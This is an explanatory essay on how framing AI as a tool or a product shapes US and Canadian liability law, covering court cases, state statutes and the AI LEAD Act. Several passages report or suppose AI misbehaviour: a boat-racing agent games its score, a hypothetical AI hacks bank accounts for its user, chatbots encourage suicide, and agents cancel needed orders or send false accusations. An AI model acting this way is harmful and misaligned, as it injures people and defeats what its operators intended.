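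4. **Policymaking.** A framing makes some policies look natural. People who call AI a product tend to reach for product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.
5. **Legislation and court decisions.** Legislators write definitions, and judges use analogies to apply old laws to new technology.

Hearings come fairly late in this sequence. Companies were marketing chatbots as assistants and companions before senators asked who should pay for the harm chatbots cause.

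The fourth and fifth stages are the best supported, because anyone can read a statute or a judgment and see which comparison it uses. The evidence for the earlier stages is mostly historical cases, and it is hard to know what would have happened with a different metaphor. Investment in electric cars, for instance, also depended on the price of batteries.

### Search engines as newspaper editors

In the 2000s, American courts began comparing search engines to newspapers. The best-known result is *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014). New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, because it left their work out of its results in the United States.

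Forty years before the Baidu case, the Supreme Court held in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to its criticism, because the First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. The judge in the Baidu case reasoned that a search engine, like a newspaper, selects and arranges material that other people have written, and that ordering Baidu to include the plaintiffs' articles would be like ordering an editor to print them. The judge therefore dismissed the case.

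Search companies had an obvious interest in being compared to newspapers. In 2012 Google commissioned a paper in which the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk argued that the First Amendment protects search results as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices.

Crootof and Ard report that critics of the decision say it ignored important differences between newspapers and search engines, including their different roles in society. Newspaper buyers expect to see an editor's selection, but people who use a search engine may expect something closer to a library catalogue, and would be surprised to learn that a whole political viewpoint was missing. The judge's comparison is reasonable for deciding whether Baidu makes choices about content, but much weaker for deciding whether its users know about those choices.

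This precedent is also harder to undo than a court's reading of a statute, because Congress can't overrule a First Amendment decision by passing an ordinary law. The newspaper comparison has since spread to social media. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on the *Miami Herald* case when it discussed how platforms choose and arrange posts. Character Technologies raised a free speech defence in the Florida chatbot case, but in May 2025 the judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech.

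### Broadband and its two categories

Congress created the two categories at issue in the broadband dispute in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" carries whatever information the customer chooses without changing it, as a telephone company does. An "information service" lets the customer store, process or retrieve information, as an email provider does. Of the two, only a telecommunications provider is a common carrier, which has to serve the public on reasonable terms.

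A broadband company does some of both. It carries data to and from the customer, and it has usually offered extras such as email. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, had to choose a category, and it repeatedly changed its choice.

| Year | Decision | Category for broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC ruling on cable broadband | Information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court upholds the FCC's ruling | Information service |
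| 2015 | FCC order | Telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC order | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC order | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Federal appeals court rejects the 2024 order | Information service |

In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a cable company "offers" its customers transmission or only a finished internet service. The majority compared the company to a car dealer, who offers cars but would not normally claim to offer engines and chassis. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared it to a pizzeria that promises to bring pizza to customers' houses, and nobody would believe such a pizzeria if it denied offering delivery. Scalia's comparison seems better, since many customers wanted the connection more than the extras. He lost because the law at the time required judges to accept an agency's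 reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

The category determined what the FCC could do. In 2010 the commission banned broadband companies from blocking websites while still classifying broadband as an information service. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2014 because the ban treated the companies as common carriers. The FCC had to move broadband to the other category before it could restore the ban, and it did both in 2015.

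The FCC reversed its classification of broadband three times in under ten years, which shows that classifications do not always become entrenched. But the two categories it chose between have lasted. Congress wrote them when most Americans who were online used dial-up, and it has not replaced them for broadband since. Regulators therefore had to pick one, even if they might have preferred something in between.

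An AI regulator would probably have less freedom to interpret its statute than the FCC had. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, and in 2025 the appeals court decided for itself how to classify broadband. If Congress writes a vague category for AI, judges will ultimately decide what belongs in it.

### Do metaphors change people's minds?

The best-known experiment on metaphors and policy is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, but both groups saw the same statistics. Asked what the city should do, about 75% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of the "virus" group.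 The rest proposed social reforms. Nearly 1,500 people took part over five experiments.

The gap of 19 percentage points was about twice the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the study. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics. But the metaphor had no detectable effect when it came at the end of the report, and most participants in both groups chose enforcement, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

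Later results are mixed. Gerard Steen, W. Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version of the report without either metaphor, and found no effect from the metaphors. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky published new experiments in 2015 in which the effect appeared again, and argued that opinions about the policies on offer had shifted since their first study. The effect may be real, but it is not reliable enough to show that a senator who says "toaster" instead of "ladder" will win votes for a different bill. Senators also have staff, lobbyists and party positions to consider, while the participants only read a paragraph about a fictional city.

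Researchers also mean different things by "frame", so their studies may not measure the same thing. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, contrasts two common meanings. One is the background knowledge that a word brings to mind, as "buy" brings to mind selling and cost. The other is a comparison that carries reasoning from one subject to another, as when people treat an argument as a war that someone can win. Stone proposes a common list of 49 frames, based on 685 metaphors in a database and checked against 82 earlier studies.

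In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants about an AI system that helped make a work of art, describing it either as a tool or as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the system seemed to participants and how they divided responsibility among those involved. This is good evidence that the choice between "tool" and "agent" can affect judgements of responsibility. However, the study concerned art, and its findings may not apply to compensation for injuries.

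People may readily blame an AI even when a study doesn't vary how the AI is described. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants gave the AI a blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. They all read the same description, so the result doesn't show how a different one would have affected the scores. The bank's customers can't recover their money from the AI, and the experiment left out the developer, whom many lawyers would think of suing first.

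*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveys participants before and after an experiment. They rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, such as a student's wrong answer in mathematics homework. Because the survey combines developers and deployers into one option, a legislator can't use it to learn whether calling AI an employee shifts blame from the developer to the deployer.

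### What the public compares AI to

Members of the public have their own comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 valid answers. Software sorted most of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers combined by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

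The researchers also used language models to score how human-like and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. This could matter for legislation if voters who think of AI as a friend want different rules from those who think of it as a library. The researchers measured how much people trusted AI and whether they intended to use it, but not what rules they wanted. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the differences in trust, and people who called AI a thief tended to trust it less.

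That is a correlation, and it could run in either direction. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust AI companies. Cheng and colleagues cite the research on crime as evidence that metaphors change behaviour, and write that the virus metaphor led people to favour rehabilitation over punishment. In the 2011 experiment, most people who read the virus metaphor still favoured enforcement, though the majority was smaller.

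### Do legislators choose the target first?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that comparisons have very little effect. On this view, legislators decide whom to regulate and then look for a comparison that justifies their choice.

The FCC's classification of broadband supports the sceptic's view. The commissioners voted on it in 2015, 2017 and 2024, each time splitting 3–2 along party lines. Democratic majorities chose "telecommunications service" in 2015 and 2024, and a Republican majority chose "information service" in 2017. The technology was essentially the same in 2017 as in 2015, but the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

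Companies choose comparisons in the same way. The Institute for Law & AI notes that social media firms have long resisted the label "media companies" and called themselves technology companies. Yet when Florida and Texas tried to restrict how the firms moderate posts, their trade association, NetChoice, relied on the rights of newspapers in its arguments at the Supreme Court. Crootof and Ard observe that lawyers have an incentive to promote misleading analogies, because the side that wins the "battle of analogies" often wins the case.

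Hawley's comparison of AI agents to products in September 2026 fits the pattern too. He seems to have wanted to hold reckless AI companies responsible and to have taken the part of product law that helped. If the comparison had led him to his rule, he would probably have chosen a stricter one than liability for recklessness.

The sceptic has a harder time explaining what happens once a comparison is in a statute. In 2010 the FCC's majority wanted to stop broadband companies from blocking websites, but it lost in court because an earlier commission had put broadband in a category that didn't allow such a rule. The judge in the Baidu case, who was not choosing an industry to regulate, decided the case by relying on a comparison with newspapers. The sceptic is probably right about most comparisons made in hearings but probably wrong about many of those in statutes and precedents, because these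 also bind people who would have chosen differently.

### A new name for the same category

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The White House explained that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

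The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so an email spam filter may well qualify. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, which excludes spam filters. Senator Bernie Sanders's call in December for a ban on superintelligence did not refer to everything that the order renames.

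The order therefore did not change anyone's liability or any developer's duty to test a model. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay the same unless someone with the authority to amend them does. A hospital suing an AI developer on 30 September would have had the same case as on 28 September. Wiley does, however, see a practical risk if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

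Officials have not even adopted the new vocabulary consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an agreement on the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but then uses "AI" four times on the same page, according to Giella. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The order could eventually affect the law because Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, gives the deadline as 60 days, which ran out on 28 November. A narrower or broader definition of AI could change how much ordinary software some federal AI laws cover, but Congress would have to pass it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman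 from California, has guaranteed that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it, not for AI in general.

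## Who is responsible if AI is a tool?

If AI is a tool, the person or company that uses it is responsible for what it does. A builder who carelessly drops a hammer on a passer-by is liable for the injury, and the passer-by has no claim against the hammer's maker unless the hammer was defective. California's Civil Code states the general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves.

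Treating AI as a tool puts liability mainly on the deployer. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans and the system turns people down because of their race, the bank is liable, just as it would be if its clerks had worked from a biased checklist. Oversight means someone at the bank reviews the system's decisions, ideally before they take effect. Legislators write rules for lending and don't regulate the technology itself.

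### IBM's wrench

The clearest statement of this position is IBM's proposal for precision regulation, which Christina Montgomery presented to senators in May 2023. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), compares AI to a wrench. She wrote that people use wrenches to build both desks and airplanes, but the rules for each product depend on how people use it, not on the wrench.

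Under her proposal, a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Companies would have to assess how high-risk systems might affect the public, and deployers would have to keep monitoring and re-testing those systems. The proposal would also regulate the technology itself by requiring developers to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on.

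The following month, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she told senators that AI needed no new liability framework, because the common law could work through most of the questions. She wanted rules aimed at companies "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals". These federal rules would override similar state laws, and agencies, rather than private plaintiffs, would enforce them. Someone harmed by a bank's AI could still sue for negligence, but not for a breach of the new rules.

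IBM sells AI to other businesses, so many of these duties would fall on its customers. The proposal therefore deserves a careful reading, but the case for it is still strong. The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, and the deployer knows which job it has given the model. Bank and hospital regulators also already know their industries. An injured person can easily find the company they dealt with, but may have no idea who built its software.

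Rules about uses also last longer. A ban on racial discrimination in lending applies whether the lender relies on a clerk, a spreadsheet or the newest AI model. Judge Frank Easterbrook argued similarly in 1996 that a special "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), cited his argument to support applying general principles to AI.

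IBM had already proposed precision regulation in a 2020 blog post, according to American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks*. At the time, a company typically bought an AI system for one job. By 2023, some people wanted separate rules for general-purpose models, an idea Montgomery called "a serious error". But a flaw in a general-purpose model affects every deployer at once, and under precision regulation thousands of them might each have to discover it separately.

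Some harms also occur without anyone misusing the technology. Leach cites Langdon Winner's history of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed. It suited large farms that could afford it, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people thought of technologies as neutral tools, which is partly why they dismissed the harvester's critics as enemies of progress. The farmers used the harvester as its designers intended, so a rule against misuse would not have helped the workers.

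### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and then applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

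The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That argument would require the chatbot to have legal personhood, which some American states now deny to AI by statute.

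Rivers called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The famous phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reproduces a press report that attributes it to the airline. The argument itself was even broader, because it would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human staff told customers.

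Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so showing that the chatbot was wrong was not enough. Moffatt also had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Rivers found that the airline had been careless, and noted that it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada did not tell Rivers what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough.

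The *Moffatt* decision is also a weak precedent. It does not bind American courts, and the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) writes in the commentary *Moffatt v Air Canada* that the decision reaffirms a "well established principle" about organisations' responsibility.

The comparison with a static page is fair to the customer, who has no reason to trust one part of a website less than another. It is less fair to the deployer, because an airline's staff can proofread a web page before publishing it but not every answer a modern chatbot might give.

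### Utah's AI Policy Act

Utah's legislature passed the first of two important statutes on blaming the machine two weeks after the Air Canada decision. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a company accused of breaking a consumer protection law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI did any of three things:

- **It "made the violative statement".** A shop is responsible if its chatbot tells a customer that a used phone is new.
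- **It "undertook the violative act".** The shop is also responsible if the AI charges the customer for a warranty that nobody ordered.
- **It "was used in furtherance of the violation".** A seller who has AI write a misleading advertisement is as responsible as one who writes it by hand.

Only the last of these describes AI purely as a tool. The other two allow for AI that appears to speak or act for itself, but make that appearance irrelevant to the company's liability.

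The rule covers only statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it does not affect an ordinary negligence claim by an injured patient. The state must also still prove its case, and many of the deceptive practices in Utah's consumer law require the seller to act "knowingly or intentionally". A shop whose chatbot invents a discount can't blame the chatbot, but it may still be able to argue that it didn't know about the discount.

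The Act also requires companies to disclose that customers are talking to generative AI if the customers ask. Licensed professionals have to disclose it without being asked. Under a separate section on crime, a person may be guilty of an offence if they intentionally prompt generative AI to commit it. IAPP's *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage* observes that the law does little to regulate the technology itself, an approach Montgomery had recommended. The Utah Legislature re-enacted the ban on blaming AI, with the same three parts, in *S.B. 226* (2025).

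### California's AB 316

California's statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is much broader. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone, and bars the defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The Assembly's privacy committee reasoned in its analysis of the bill that "AI are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings".

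In tort law, a defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent cause comes between its carelessness and the injury. If a mechanic leaves a car unlocked and a thief steals it and runs someone over, the mechanic may argue that the thief's decision broke the chain of causation. AB 316 stops a company from making the same argument about its own AI's decision.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ doesn't properly test how the software responds to construction zones. A car then reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates when it should stop, and severely injures a pedestrian. The table applies AB 316 to four arguments that XYZ might make.

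| XYZ's argument | Type of defence | Can XYZ still make it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software decided to accelerate by itself | AI autonomy | No |
| The brakes had failed, so the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway | Causation | Yes |
| No reasonable company could have expected this | Foreseeability | Yes |
| The carmaker should have fitted a manual override | Comparative fault | Yes |

XYZ may still lose on all four. Road closures are common, for instance, so a court would probably find that XYZ should have tested for them. Comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility among parties according to how much each was to blame. The statute refers to the fault of another "person or entity", so XYZ could presumably assign part of the blame to the carmaker but none to the software.

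The Assembly first passed the bill without the list of surviving defences. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error, and risk creating strict liability. The Senate added the list in September 2025, and the Assembly approved the amended bill 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The legislature's final analysis still describes the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but the amended text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Judges will therefore have to distinguish "the AI did it, so we are not responsible" from "nobody could have expected this, so we were not careless". A good lawyer will choose the second argument, which a company could support with much the same evidence as the first.

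AB 316 therefore removes less than its supporters' slogans suggest. The law firm Jones Walker calls it narrow and notes that it does not create strict liability (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, 2026). The defence it bans may have helped defendants little, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant using it successfully.

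The statute also does not specify which company pays. LCW's *AB 316* (2025), a law firm's note for public employers, interprets it to mean that the user of AI may be liable. That is too narrow, since the statute also names developers. An employer whose software rejects older applicants can still blame the company that designed it, but not the software itself.

JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects California's law to a 1979 IBM training manual, which states that a computer can never be accountable and therefore must never make a management decision. The state's legislators accepted the same premise but concluded that computers may make decisions as long as people and companies answer for them.

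### What can a deployer foresee?

The deployer of an AI agent has less control over it than a person has over a hammer, because the deployer gives the agent a goal and some powers, and the agent chooses the steps. The California committee that called AI a tool also expected cases in which an AI's actions are "not desired by its owner or traceable to a human design choice".

One of its examples is a system that Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, trained to play a boat-racing video game. Amodei wanted the system to win races, but he trained it to score points. It learned to score more by driving in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire. This surprised Amodei even though he had built the system and could watch it learn. A hospital that buys a finished system from a developer knows far less about that system than Amodei knew about his.

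Deployers may still be liable for an AI error they did not predict, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. For example, a hospital may not foresee that its AI purchasing agent will misread an invoice and cancel an insulin order, but it can easily foresee that an agent with the power to cancel orders might cancel one that patients need.

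The hospital can also limit the agent's powers in advance, for example by blocking it from cancelling essential medicines. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of such limits and of their testing, monitoring and approval rules, because these records will help them more in court than arguing that the machine acted autonomously. This is good advice, but it changes what supervising a tool involves, because the deployer no longer directs each action and must instead predict which kinds of action to forbid.

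### How much can a person review?

Human review works well when a system produces a few important outputs. A doctor can compare an AI's suggested diagnosis with the patient's test results and reject it, but needs enough time and information to do so.

Suppose instead that the hospital's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. One reviewer can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the hospital would need 42 reviewers to check them all. With only one, it would check 2.4% of them. If ten actions a day are harmful and the reviewer picks at random, the reviewer will find a harmful one about every four days. In that time, the agent will have taken about 40 other harmful actions.

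Reviewers also make mistakes. The California committee warns of "automation bias", the tendency to assume that a machine performs better and more fairly than people. Someone who has approved thousands of correct orders in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one. Even a careful reviewer may see only the final order and not the misread invoice that led to it.

The hospital could do better by requiring approval only for risky actions, such as any change to an order for essential medicines. One person might then be enough. But the hospital would need to know in advance which actions are risky, and an agent can cause serious harm through a series of steps that each look routine.

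The limits of review affect who pays. Under negligence law, a hospital that chose its system sensibly, restricted its powers and reviewed a reasonable share of its actions has probably taken reasonable care. If the agent still harms a patient in a way nobody could have foreseen, the hospital may owe nothing. AB 316 doesn't change that result, and the patient bears the loss unless they have a claim against the developer.

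### Would deployers make developers pay?

Defenders of deployer liability have a good reply to the complaint that deployers lack control. Deployers choose which systems to buy, and they will choose safer ones if they have to pay for accidents. The sponsor of AB 316, Assemblymember Maggy Krell, argued that the bill would encourage "careful vetting of AI products before they are used".

Suppose a hospital can buy a system for $1 million with a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm, or a cheaper one for $800,000 with a 10% chance of causing the same harm. If the hospital doesn't have to pay for accidents, it will buy the cheaper one. If it does, its expected total cost is $1.5 million for the safer system and $1.8 million for the cheaper one, so it will buy the safer one. Developers then have a reason to make safer systems, even if patients never sue the developers themselves.

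A negligence rule can lead to the same choice, because spending another $200,000 to prevent $500,000 of expected harm is a reasonable precaution under Learned Hand's rule. But the hospital has to know the failure rates, and the developer has most of that information. Montgomery's proposal that developers disclose how their models perform would therefore make deployer liability considerably more effective.

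A deployer can also demand an indemnity, a contractual promise by the developer to reimburse it for certain claims. If a patient wins $10 million from a hospital, the hospital recovers the money from the developer. The patient only has to sue the hospital, and the developer, which can fix the software, pays the cost.

Developers do indemnify customers against some risks. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. A promise to cover whatever an agent might do is much more open-ended, and a developer may refuse or cap the amount. A large hospital chain may have enough bargaining power to insist, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. If the clinic has no indemnity and can't pay a large judgment, the patient may get very little.

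Private individuals who use AI are in the weakest position. AB 316 applies to anyone who "used" AI, which presumably includes someone whose personal assistant software emails a false accusation about a neighbour to the neighbour's employer. The user can't blame the software, but had no practical way to test it or negotiate with its developer. The neighbour might do better to sue the developer, probably by arguing that the assistant was a defective product.

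## Who is responsible if AI is a product?

If AI is a product, its developer pays for harm that a defect causes, even if the developer took great care and never dealt with the injured person. American judges developed this rule for physical objects. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the forehead, and the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable. It reasoned that companies that market defective products should bear the cost of injuries, rather than the injured people, who are "powerless to protect themselves". Most other states adopted similar rules.

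Someone who sues over a chatbot under these rules has to show that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective. The harm must also be of a kind that product liability covers, mainly injuries to people and damage to property. The rules would probably not help someone who loses a job because a neighbour's AI assistant emailed a false accusation to their employer.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, like a bicycle with a cracked weld. The maker is liable no matter how carefully it made the product. Copies of software are normally identical, so manufacturing defects in chatbots should be rare. One could occur if a company meant to run a safety filter on all its servers, but a failed update left it off on some of them.

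A design defect affects every copy of a product because the plan itself is dangerous. Most complaints that parents have made about chatbots concern this kind of defect, since the parents object to how the company built the chatbot for everyone, not to a fault in their child's copy.

The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that the maker could have foreseen. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. That warns users about false information, but it doesn't warn parents that a child may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

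### Two tests for a bad design

Courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ on which they prefer. Under one, the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose father testified to the Senate in 2025, argues that ChatGPT is defective under this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

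The test suits the Raine family's case fairly well, since a jury needs no expert to decide whether people expect a homework helper to encourage suicide. It works less well for subtle errors. It could also excuse developers over time, because people who learn that chatbots often invent facts will stop expecting accuracy.

Under the risk-utility test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines cause $10 million of harm a year. A version that checks doses against a pharmacy database would prevent $7.5 million of that harm and cost $3 million a year to run. The developer should have used the safer version, so the original design is defective.

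If the safer version also refuses 100,000 harmless questions a year, each worth $50 to the person asking, the lost usefulness adds $5 million and brings its total cost to $8 million. That is more than the $7.5 million the safer version would save, so the original design is not defective, and the patients bear the whole $10 million loss.

This is almost the same calculation as Learned Hand's rule for negligence, except that the court judges the product rather than the developer's conduct. "Strict" liability for design is therefore often less strict than the name suggests. California law is more favorable to injured people. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

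### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son Sewell. She alleged that he became addicted to Character.AI, which was then rated for ages 12 and over, and that he talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

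Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida's courts take their strict liability rule from a legal text whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied partly on an earlier case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. The plaintiff claimed that Lyft's app had distracted a driver, who then hit him. A Florida court treated the app as a product because his complaint was about how the app worked, not any ideas in it.

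Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some concerned what the chatbots had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned design choices. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its chatbots imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

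In their free speech defence, the defendants compared the chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which are constitutionally protected. Conway answered that the comparison depended on *how* Character.AI resembled those media. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together count as speech. But she ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the defence again later.

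Conway also let most of the other claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and a claim that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product. After the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

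Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, reads the order as a finding that the app is a product for claims about its design, while an article on Mondaq describes the question as still open. Winston & Strawn's reading is closer to the text, but other courts don't have to follow the order. The law professor Eric Goldman warns that early wins like Garcia's may offer "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

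A higher court may answer the question in the cases against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the coordination order, lists the Raine family's suit among them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families were still in court in December 2026.

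### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's bill would settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one. Hawley argues for the bill by pointing out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asking why AI should be any different (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

Section 3 of the bill classes AI systems as "covered products". Its definition covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to affect decisions, which might include a spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants. The bill's definition of harm is also broader than in ordinary product law. It includes financial and reputational injury, so someone who lost a job over an AI assistant's email could sue.

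**Section 101** creates four claims against developers. In each, the injured person also has to prove that the failure or defect caused the harm.

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design | It never tested whether a medical chatbot gives safe doses |
| Careless warnings | The developer did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings | It did not tell parents that a chatbot may discuss sex |
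| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific promise | It advertised age checks that did not work |
| Defective product | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed | It shipped some copies without the safety filter |

The first two claims are forms of negligence. For careless design, the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design used was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. A system is defective if it breaks a safety law that applies to it, but obeying such laws is not a complete defence. Developers don't have to warn of obvious risks, though the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

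The fourth claim is strict, so the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". But the bill doesn't define a "defective condition", and it attaches the alternative-design requirement only to claims of careless design. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, also lists the two claims separately. An injured person could therefore argue that a strict claim requires showing only that the product failed to meet consumer expectations. A developer could answer that Congress would not have created an alternative-design requirement that is so easy to avoid. How strict the law was would depend largely on which reading judges chose.

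Under Sections 102 and 302, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. It is also liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek reimbursement. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is in the case and able to pay. A hospital that used a system as intended would usually be dismissed from a patient's lawsuit, whereas it would be the main defendant if AI were treated as a tool.

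A hospital could also be careless without modifying or misusing the system, for example by ignoring repeated signs that it was making mistakes. The bill gives patients no federal claim for that, but they could probably still sue for negligence under state law, because section 304 overrides state law only where the two conflict.

Section 201 would help small deployers by making contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A clinic, for example, would no longer be bound by such a limit in the developer's standard terms.

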